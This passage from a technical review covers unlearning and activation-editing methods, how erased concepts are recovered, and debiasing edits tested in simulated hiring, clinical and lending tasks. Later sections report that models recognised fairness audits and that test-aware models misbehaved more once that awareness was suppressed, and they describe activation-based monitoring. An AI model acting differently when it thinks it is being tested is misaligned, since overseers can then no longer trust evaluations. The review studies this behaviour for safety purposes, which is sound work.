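RMU and PISCES had similar scores before relearning. Afterwards, the RMU models had nearly all of their knowledge back, and the PISCES models had about 65% of theirs. So PISCES seems to have removed something that RMU left in place, though much of the knowledge could still be recovered. The pattern was similar on the smaller Gemma model, which kept 14.3% of its original accuracy after PISCES and had 51.5% after relearning.

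How well PISCES works depends on the autoencoder. It did best on concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which had none. This seriously limits its use in safety work, since an engineer can't choose which concepts an autoencoder learns features for.

It is also unclear whether the method deletes knowledge or suppresses it. Setting a feature to zero would remove the concept from a vector, but setting it to a negative value makes the neuron push the output away from Harry Potter whenever it is active, which seems more like suppression. Also, every question about an erased concept required a written answer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) report that PISCES did poorly on multiple-choice questions and describe it as aimed at suppressing output. Two of the three also worked on PISCES, so the criticism does not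 come from a competing group.

### Editing the tokens as well as the layers

Suslik and colleagues suspected that erased knowledge comes back partly because researchers had been editing only the MLP layers. Before its first layer runs, a model looks up an *embedding* for each token, which is a fixed list of numbers. The embedding of "Hogwarts" already contains a fair amount of information about Harry Potter, and edits to later layers don't change it.

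Their method, EMBER, breaks embeddings into shared features. It takes the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones, and approximates each token's embedding as a weighted sum of features, allowing each feature to appear in only 1% of the tokens. A feature counts as belonging to the concept if its average weight is much larger on tokens found only in the concept's sentences than on tokens found only in the others. Another language model then checks the candidates. For each affected token, EMBER makes the change

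new embedding = old embedding − δ × (the concept's features in that token).

If the embedding of "Harry" combines a first name with the boy wizard, the edit should remove only the wizard part. Setting δ = 1 subtracts exactly the estimated wizard part, but Suslik and colleagues found that larger values often worked better. After one such edit, combined with changes to the MLP layers, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex. When prompted to name the main character in Harry Potter, it responded with a request for more context.

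Researchers combined EMBER with existing methods and tested 18 concepts, mainly with four-option multiple-choice questions. CRISP trains a model to suppress autoencoder features, and SNMF uses a factorisation like EMBER's to remove features from the MLP layers. The results below are for Llama 3.1.

| Method | Erased concept | After relearning | Similar topics | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
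| No edit | 84.4% | – | 92.4% | 1.96 |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% | 1.95 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% | 1.90 |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% | 1.92 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% | 1.91 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% | 1.92 |

Guessing would score 25%, so the unedited model scored 59.4 points above chance. After relearning, the model edited with RMU had regained 45 of those points, about three quarters. With EMBER added to RMU, it regained 22, and the model edited with SNMF and EMBER regained only 10, about a sixth. Before relearning, RMU had looked close to perfect, much like the methods that scored well in the neuron study. Adding EMBER helped less on Gemma, where the result after relearning fell from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

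This is the best evidence so far that an edit can remove a large part of a concept from a language model, and the idea is simple enough that other methods could adopt it. However, every method in the table also lost between 11 and 16 points of accuracy on similar topics, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter. That loss may be acceptable for fiction, but a hospital that erased one withdrawn drug and lost that much accuracy on related drugs would have made its model worse.

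EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary, and most of the damage to ordinary writing affects words closely tied to the concept. After an edit that erased Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. Because the edited tokens are English, the method wouldn't suppress the concept in another language.

### When a later edit disturbs an earlier one

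Relearning tests involve deliberate training on the erased subject. An erasure can also weaken because the developer edits something else.

A later edit can partly undo an earlier one, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a representation is (1, −1) and its first number carries a fact about the Eiffel Tower. An engineer erases the fact by setting that number to zero, leaving (0, −1). Later the engineer removes another concept, which lies along the direction (1, 1). This changes (0, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), restoring half of the erased number. Making the two edits in the opposite order would have given (0, −1). Edits along directions at right angles don't interfere like this, but in a network that represents many concepts, the directions overlap.

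Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, looked for this effect in AI Engram, an editing method that Kwon and colleagues published the same year. AI Engram estimates which part of each weight matrix responds to a concept and subtracts it. Kwon and colleagues suggested that engineers could combine such edits in any order and get the same model. Schessl erased three facts in turn from each of three small models: that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas makes insulin.

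Schessl measured forgetting in *nats*, calculated as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. For longer answers, Schessl averaged this value over the tokens. Zero nats means a probability of 1, and each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The table converts the Eiffel Tower scores into probabilities, treating the answer as a single token.

| Model | Before any edit | After erasing the Eiffel Tower | After erasing the other two facts |
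|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09 nats (91%) | 13.20 nats (1 in 540,000) | 9.88 nats (1 in 19,500) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.05 nats (95%) | 8.91 nats (1 in 7,400) | 4.85 nats (1 in 128) |

In Qwen3, the score rose after the Colosseum edit, then fell below its earlier level after the insulin edit. In Qwen2, it fell after both edits. A third model, TinyLlama, showed little effect, but it had barely any knowledge of the fact to begin with.

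Schessl describes this as erased knowledge partly returning, which may be too strong. Qwen3 chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, so a random choice would score about 11.9 nats. At 13.20, the edited model gave the right answer a lower probability than a random choice would. Further damage to the model could easily move such an extreme score back towards the middle without restoring any knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. The result for Qwen2 is harder to dismiss, but a model that retained only the information that the answer was a famous city might also give Paris a chance of 1 in 128. Measuring the probabilities of other cities would help settle this. In any case, neither model came close to recovering the fact.

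The evidence that order matters is firmer. Schessl erased facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3, and neither edit targeted the Colosseum. Yet one order left the Colosseum fact with a probability of 43% (0.85 nats), while the reverse order left it with 0.15% (6.50 nats). In all three models, swapping the order made a bigger difference for this pair than for the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python. Activations for unedited facts also drifted further from their original state with every edit.

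This evidence comes from six facts, one editing method at one strength, and models with about a billion weights or fewer. Larger models may have room to keep concepts further apart. Still, a company that deletes people's records as requests arrive should repeat its earlier deletion tests after each new edit. Repeating them takes little effort, and a passed test shows only that the deletion held when the test was run.

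### Image generators after release

People who download an open image generator often train it further, for example to draw their own dog or imitate a house style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that this ordinary customisation can weaken or reverse the erasure of a concept. The developer can neither control nor see this later training, so the erasure has to survive it.

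To find out why removed concepts return, Li and colleagues examined *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between positions, for instance from words in a prompt to regions of an image. Some heads hardly change when users customise a model. The researchers scored each head on how closely the main directions of its output stay aligned with the original ones, and on how much the size of its output changes, counting a doubling and a halving as equal. For a single direction, the alignment score is the squared cosine of the angle between old and new, so it is 1 if the direction doesn't change and 0.25 if it turns by 60 degrees.

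After customisation, the most stable heads in erased models were closer than other heads to their state in the original, unerased generator. Later training therefore tends to reverse an erasure that relies on changing those heads. Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, leaves the stable heads' weights untouched during erasure and changes other parts of the network instead. They report that concepts returned less often under several kinds of customisation, while the generator still suppressed the target and drew other things well.

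The strategy is slightly surprising because it puts the edit in the parts of the network that later training changes most, where longer or more varied training might overwrite it. Li and colleagues also identified the stable heads using three popular customisation methods, and a head that is stable under those three may not be stable under a fourth. They criticise an earlier defence for similarly depending on a sample of training methods. Even so, SHACE is designed to make the edit survive later training, whereas most erasure methods have aimed only at a good result at release.

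### Keeping material out of training

A developer can avoid the question of whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden by filtering it out of the training data. The weights then hold nothing for later training to recover. The model could still learn the subject from new documents, but so could a model after perfect unlearning, and no edit to the current weights can prevent that.

Filtering training data requires labeling harmful material across billions of documents. This is expensive, and the labels will miss some harmful material and flag some that is harmless. Much of the harmful material is also in documents that don't look dangerous. A chemistry textbook contains facts that a poisoner could use, but a model trained without chemistry textbooks would be a poor assistant for a pharmacist. Filtering also can't remove a fact that becomes unwanted after training.

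Anthropic has been working on an alternative called GRAM, which is meant to control access to dual-use skills (those with both harmless and harmful uses) more robustly. The research is early, and Anthropic hasn't tried GRAM in any Claude model or at the scale of the largest models. It has measured GRAM's effects by how well a model predicts text, not by how well it does real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM or data filtering to separate cleanly. If so, a developer would have to choose between a model that knows some dangerous things and one that is worse at legitimate work.

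## Trials in hiring, lending and clinical tasks

An employer worried about discrimination wants to keep race and gender from affecting who gets an interview. Information about both can stay in the model, whereas a developer removing dangerous material wants to take information out. Three pairs of researchers have tested edits on decisions where discrimination is a concern, in hiring, clinical notes and mortgage lending, and got very different results. All three trials were simulations in which the researchers altered applications or patient notes and recorded the models' answers, so no edited model affected a real person's job, loan or treatment.

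### Hiring with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks started with a test that models usually pass. They gave four open models résumés with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. The prompt also told the models not to discriminate. Averaged over four versions of that instruction, the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was about 2 percentage points or less in every model.

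They then made the prompt more like one an employer might write, by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the prompt still included the instructions against discrimination. When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

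Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Their edit, *affine concept editing*, clamps every activation to the midpoint between two groups along a chosen direction. For race, it works as follows at each layer:

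1. Run the model on short invented decision scenarios and average the activations separately for Black and White applicants, which gives two means, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one mean from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the whole vector to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
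4. When the model runs on a real résumé, change each activation v to v − (v·u − b)u.

The engineer does the same for gender and applies both corrections at every token and every layer.

In the toy résumé network, men averaged (3, 5) and women (5, 3). Suppose the second number has twice the standard deviation of the first. Scaling by standard deviation changes the difference from (−2, 2) to (−2, 1), and the edit moves the average man to (4.2, 4.4) and the average woman to (3.8, 3.6). A later layer that reads along (−2, 1) now gets −4 for both. But the two averages still differ, so by the theorem in *LEACE* a new linear probe could still detect gender. Without the scaling, the edit would have moved both averages to (4, 4). Karvonen and Marks kept the scaling because it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general knowledge. Their edit therefore has no mathematical guarantee and has to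 be judged by its results.

The gaps fell below 1 point in most settings and stayed below 2.5 points in all of them. The table shows the drop in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Edited model | Points lost | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
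| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

Using a midpoint mattered because, in early experiments, setting the component along each direction to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings with no bias to correct, the midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. That is reassuring, although a stable average could hide changes in which applicants the model accepts.

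Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés with no names. They added a line saying that the applicant was active in the alumni tech network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The unedited models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap. The edit used directions computed from a separate set of invented scenarios, so its success suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, rather than just responding to prestige or other things a college signals.

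The trial edited only the four open models in the table, though it also audited GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders can't edit a closed model this way because the edit requires reading and changing activations at every layer, and the developer gives customers only the model's output. An employer using a closed model would need its developer to build the edit and keep it switched on.

The trial also represented only part of real hiring, since most of the prompts had no detailed job description and the edit covered only Black and White applicants and two genders. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* traced the penalty for disabled candidates to alignment training, which had moved the models' internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds and those of race and gender towards higher odds. An employer who edited only the representations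 of race and gender would have no reason to expect that penalty to shrink.

### An earlier edit that failed on a bulleted list

No independent team appears to have repeated this trial. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) is the closest comparison, though it is slightly older and less encouraging. Nguyen and Tan edited two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, that were making invented university admissions and hiring decisions. They searched for a set of directions along which copying one applicant's values into another applicant's activation would change the decision just as swapping the names would. For Gemma, the most useful set had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, a much broader edit than one direction for each attribute.

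They then replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average across races. To measure bias, they gave the model the same qualifications under names from four racial groups. The bias score is 0 if the decision never changes and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. The edit reduced Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring. It reduced Llama's bias by about a third in admissions but didn't work in hiring.

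Deleting the directions altogether reduced Gemma's bias score in hiring to 0, the best possible, because the model rejected every applicant. Judged by the bias score alone, this edit would rank as the best in the experiment.

The edit's effect also depended on the prompt's layout. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, applying the edit cut Gemma's average acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The edit did carry over from admissions to hiring when the layout stayed similar.

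This failure was one reason Karvonen and Marks computed their directions on invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Their edit passed that harder test. They also used larger models and edited every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token of the prompt. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

### Race in clinical notes

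In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace edited a feature in Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The feature responded to African-American ethnicity but also to cocaine use and incarceration. To test whether it could affect answers, they strengthened it and asked the models whether the patients in 500 summaries of hospital stays were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

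The researchers chose the strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the size of the jump is a poor guide to ordinary use. The models' explanations are more worrying, because none of them mentioned race as a reason.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by removing the feature. In a simple task, the models generated 500 fictional patients with a given condition. The table shows the proportion who were Black.

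| Condition and model | Feature removed | Prompt against stereotypes | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids (9B model) | 73% | 84% | 99% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B model) | 52% | 71% | 85% |
| Cocaine abuse (2B model) | 46% | 64% | 88% |

Removing the feature always lowered the proportion of Black patients more than prompting did. But gestational hypertension and fibroids are more common among Black patients, so the correct proportion isn't zero. Lowering it is an improvement only up to a point, and the experiment didn't define that point.

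The later experiments were closer to clinical work. In most of them, a model read a summary of a real patient's hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each summary that differed only in the patient's stated race. They also used 100 written scenarios in which the patient should receive pain medication. For each pair, they subtracted the model's raw score for "no" from its raw score for "yes" and compared the results.

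Race shifted this score by 0.15 to 0.51 across all five combinations of task and model. A shift of 0.15 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 1.16, and a shift of 0.51 by 1.67. The edit removed every feature related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, but narrowed the gap by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and not at all in the other three cases. Removing the features from five layers at once worked no better. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five cases. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

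Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a simple task may depend on one fairly isolated representation of race, while in realistic notes race is more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found something similar in three other open models, where explicit labels such as "African" and indirect cues such as a patient's language or country activated partly different neurons.

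Hu and colleagues also tested an edit on models asked to guess a patient's race from indirect cues. Before the edit, Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the neurons tied to explicit labels eliminated each model's most common error, but reversing those tied to indirect cues left some of it in place. The test was fairly easy to pass because the patients in those errors were all White, so suppressing the wrong label was likely to help. The result also provides little evidence about bias in treatment. At the highest edit strength tested, 63% of Qwen's answers no longer named any of the available groups.

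Even an edit that removed race completely might be wrong in medicine. If a condition is more common in one racial group than in another, predictions that are independent of race must be wrong for some patients. The same applies to any other concept related to the task.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, studied this problem mathematically and on seven datasets, two of them collections of chest X-rays. They found that forcing representations to be independent of demographic groups can hinder efforts to reduce bias and can even create new biases. They distinguish independence across all patients from independence among patients with the same diagnosis, and the hospital that wanted to hide chest tubes faced the same choice. Ahsan and Wallace avoided the first kind by choosing tasks in which race should not affect the answer. For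 example, a doctor checking a woman's notes for signs of fibroids needs to know what the notes contain, not how common fibroids are in her racial group.

### Equal mortgage decisions from unequal representations

A model can also give equal decisions while its representations still differ by race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested this on mortgage applications with Gemma-3 12B. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of the others. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated one.

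The average difference between the model's activations for the two versions grew from layer to layer and then shrank sharply at the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations. They used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. With a multiplier of 40, pushing the approved White-associated applications towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

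Tripathy and Buckmann emphasise that the effect was lopsided, since the other three combinations produced few reversals. Part of this is expected if the vector simply makes approval less likely, because adding it can then reverse only approvals and subtracting it can reverse only denials, as the last column of the table shows.

| Original decision | Push | Reversals in Gemma-3 | Reversals expected from a simple push |
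|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | Towards Black average | Nearly all | Yes |
| Black-associated name, approved | Towards White average | Few | No |
| White-associated name, denied | Towards Black average | Few | No |
| Black-associated name, denied | Towards White average | Few | Yes |

Only the last row is surprising. The model may treat the two directions differently, as Tripathy and Buckmann believe. But the denied applicants may also have been further from the cut-off than the approved ones, and so harder to move across it.

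The pattern didn't carry over to other models. Qwen2.5-14B also gave equal decisions, but steering it was most effective on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. In Llama 3.1-8B, steering made the answers incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions. A bank would have to map the risk separately for each model.

It is also unclear how much the reversals reveal about ordinary decisions. The average difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produced a far bigger push than any name would. Such a push could activate one of the dormant pathways Makelov and colleagues described, which real applications never use. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann computed vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race, and these reversed far fewer decisions. That supports their view that race matters here, not just the change of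 name, but those vectors were also much shorter, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push.

Being able to change a model's decisions also does not prove that the model is biased. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* built a vector from the difference between résumés that suited a job and résumés from another profession. Steering with this vector changed hiring rates in every model tested, but the study found no significant racial or gender gap in those rates.

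The mortgage result still matters for editing because the same model, Gemma-3 12B, was nearly even-handed in the hiring trial until the prompt included details about a real company. The mortgage prompt gave only six facts about the applicant and asked for a one-letter answer. Equal approval rates are good evidence that the model is even-handed on that prompt, but a lender that added its own policies and marketing language would need to test again.

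### Why the results differ

The trials differ in almost every way, so no single comparison between them can explain why the edit worked in hiring but mostly failed on clinical notes.

| | Hiring | Clinical notes | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models edited | Four, 12–27 billion weights | Two, 2 and 9 billion | Three, 8–14 billion |
| How the text signalled race | Names or colleges | Stated outright | Names |
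| Direction edited | Difference between group averages | Autoencoder features | Difference between group averages |
| Where | Every layer | One middle layer, or five | One layer at a time |
| Purpose | Remove a gap | Remove a gap | Create a gap |
| Measure | Interview rates | Raw scores for "yes" and "no" | Reversed decisions |

The method is the most likely explanation. Tripathy and Buckmann also searched four layers of Gemma-3 for autoencoder features connected with race and found none, yet they could reverse the model's decisions using the difference between group averages. That difference includes whatever separates the two groups, even if it is spread over many features. Removing a few features leaves the rest in place. This would explain why Ahsan and Wallace's edit had so little effect, although a larger autoencoder might have done better.

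Differences between the tasks probably contributed too. A person's race doesn't affect how well they write software, so an edit can remove it from a model's representation of a résumé without losing anything the employer needs. With a clinical note, removing race may also remove useful medical information.

Differences in measurement make the contrast look sharper than it is. If a model can answer only "yes" or "no", a shift of 0.15 in the raw scores changes the probability of a "yes" by at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of 0.51 changes it by at most 13. Most of the clinical gaps were therefore smaller than the hiring gaps before editing, so there was less for an edit to remove.

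The bias that needs editing depends on the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 paired applications through each of 14 models and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between older and newer generations. Only one model favoured White-associated names, and it also favoured men. This fits the difference between Nguyen and Tan's Gemma 2B, which preferred White and Asian applicants, and the models in the later hiring trial, which preferred Black applicants. An edit that pushes a model away from an assumed bias could therefore increase the bias in a newer model. Moving all applicants to a midpoint is safer because it doesn't depend on which group the model favours.

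An easy, direct test would be to apply the midpoint edit from the hiring trial to Ahsan and Wallace's clinical notes, using the same Gemma-2 models. If the gaps closed, the problem would lie in the autoencoder features. If the gaps remained, or the models became worse at reading the notes, the problem would lie in the task.

### Measured bias depends on the audit

Engineers must measure bias before and after an edit to tell whether the edit reduced it, and such measurements are fragile. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. Only the applicants' names signalled race and gender.

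None of the 36 comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A team that shuffled its applicants between the "before" and "after" tests could mistake an effect of list order for an effect of the edit.

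The models also seemed to recognise many of the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications under names from different racial groups and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked the applicants as tied in every such case. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove the models were hiding a preference. But an audit that always ends in a tie can't detect bias or show that an edit removed it. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by mixing the names with applications of different quality.

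In one of their checks, rewording the instructions changed the gap between Black and White applicants' ratings by 0.01 points when both groups had the same applications. The rewording had first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points compared with White applicants', because the two groups had received different applications in that part of the experiment.

These findings don't refute the hiring trial, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they added details about a company. The newer models may be fairer, or the trial may not have used the kind of prompt that brings out the bias. The trial could also have missed a small bias. When the researchers added artificial gaps to the rankings, they could reliably detect gaps of a quarter of a place or more but not gaps of a tenth or less. A bias that small could still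 affect many people if a company screened millions of applications.

Their recommendations would also suit a trial of an edit. An engineer should use several question formats and plant a known bias to check that the test can detect it. Anyone comparing subgroups should check that each group received the same applications.

### Larger edits that reversed the bias

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, found that enlarging a small edit that reduces bias can backfire. They fed small models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and scored each neuron by how much its activation changed between the two sentences. They then permanently switched off the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero.

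They measured the result with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions contain the answer. Others don't give enough information to answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The score is positive if the model's errors tend to follow the stereotype and negative if they tend to go against it.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Religious bias, answer not given | Religious bias, answer given |
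|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, switching off five neurons reduced one kind of bias but increased the other, and switching off 40 made both worse than before the edit. In the larger model, switching off five neurons did slight harm, while switching off 20 greatly reduced one bias score and reversed the other.

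Martra and colleagues blame their scoring method, which measures how strongly a neuron responds to a change of religion but not which way it pushes the answer. Suppose three neurons contribute +4, −3 and +1 to a stereotyped answer, for a total of +2. Switching off the strongest leaves −2, which reverses the bias. Switching off the two strongest leaves +1, so the larger edit returns the bias to its original direction.

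The usual check for side effects didn't reveal the problem. Martra and colleagues ran it on four of their edits to the smaller model, which kept an average of 99.49% of its scores on general tests. That isn't surprising, because even the largest edit changed only 40 of 131,072 neurons. They call the intervention "extremely surgical", but although it left other abilities nearly intact, it didn't reliably achieve its target.

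The effect of an edit also varied between individual answers. After an edit to five neurons, the model continued a story about a Black man and a police officer with a demand to search him instead of a threat to shoot him. The same edit made a story about a Latino family more hostile, with neighbours who "started to hate them".

The affine edit used in hiring avoids this mistake because the difference between two averages keeps its sign. The pruning results come from testing models with at most 3 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, so we can't use them to predict what would happen in a large hiring model. But they show that an engineer has to measure the target bias again at every strength of the edit.

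### Removing names instead

An employer could delete the applicant's name before trying to edit activations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested this on Japanese résumés with five models, all of which favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender had no effect, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the bias. Removing the name doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on closed models.

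It works less well when the rest of the résumé contains the same information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering typical of a particular ethnicity and gender. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Across 18 models, applicants whose details suggested Chinese or Caucasian men tended to do best, although every version for a given job had the same qualifications. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the bias worse in some cases.

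An employer could delete the languages too, but some jobs require them. An internal edit could be most useful here, because it could leave the word "Tamil" on the résumé while reducing what the model infers from it about ethnicity. The college experiment suggests that this is possible for Black and White applicants in the United States. For Singapore, an engineer would need to find new directions for four ethnic groups and check that the edited model could still identify Tamil speakers when a job requires the language.

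## What developers report and what regulators require

The trials in hiring, lending and medicine were all simulations. There appears to be no public record of a developer relying on an edited representation in a system that decides real cases in these fields. A bank or hospital could be using one privately, since companies publish little about how they adjust their models. In the documents they have published, developers mostly use steering to test models.

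### Steering in tests and monitoring in products

Anthropic once released a steered model to the public as a demonstration. "Golden Gate Claude", available for about a day in May 2024, was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which engineers had strengthened a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

Later that year, in *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested something closer to practical use by steering the same model with 29 features related to social bias. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering changed the model's answers without much loss of ability, and a feature for neutrality lowered several bias scores. But features also had effects that their labels didn't suggest. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also affected age bias.

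Anthropic has since used steering in safety evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, so auditors look for a direction that represents this recognition, suppress it and run the test again. Misbehaviour rose in some of the tests described in the September 2025 system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers similar tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited the Sonnet work as a case where simple steering had beaten more complex methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was then moving from trying to understand models fully to work it could check on current ones.

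An imprecise edit does much less harm in a test than in a product. If suppressing the direction also makes the model careless in some unrelated way, the auditors get a false alarm, which they can investigate by steering along random directions. The same side effect in a lending model would harm applicants. The auditors' edit also only has to last as long as the test.

When developers use activations in day-to-day operations, they mainly read them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes. The later stages are a model that reviews the behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to the findings.

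Anthropic has a tool that translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the auditors used the tool to find cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Someone could in principle edit an activation by changing its description and converting it back, but the auditors used the tool for diagnosis.

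Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such tools soon because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may catch fewer faults. The company's interpretability team has therefore turned from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Tools for reading activations already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

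That judgement concerns reading activations, and editing them is harder to do safely. A monitoring error leaves the model's answer unchanged, and another check may still catch the fault, whereas a bad edit changes the answer. If Anthropic won't rely mainly on reading its own models' activations, a hospital has little reason to rely on an edit without other safeguards.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

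The Chinese company Moonshot changed the training data to make a model less dangerous. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot introduced the model in October 2026 and called it its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company planned to publish the weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

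Moonshot also trained a version without those cuts for comparison. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

One likely reason is that finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, and Moonshot wanted the model to program well. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Another likely reason is that K3.1 Pro was built by training Kimi K3 further, so filtering the new data probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned about attacks. Filtering gives its strongest assurance when a developer does it from the start of training.

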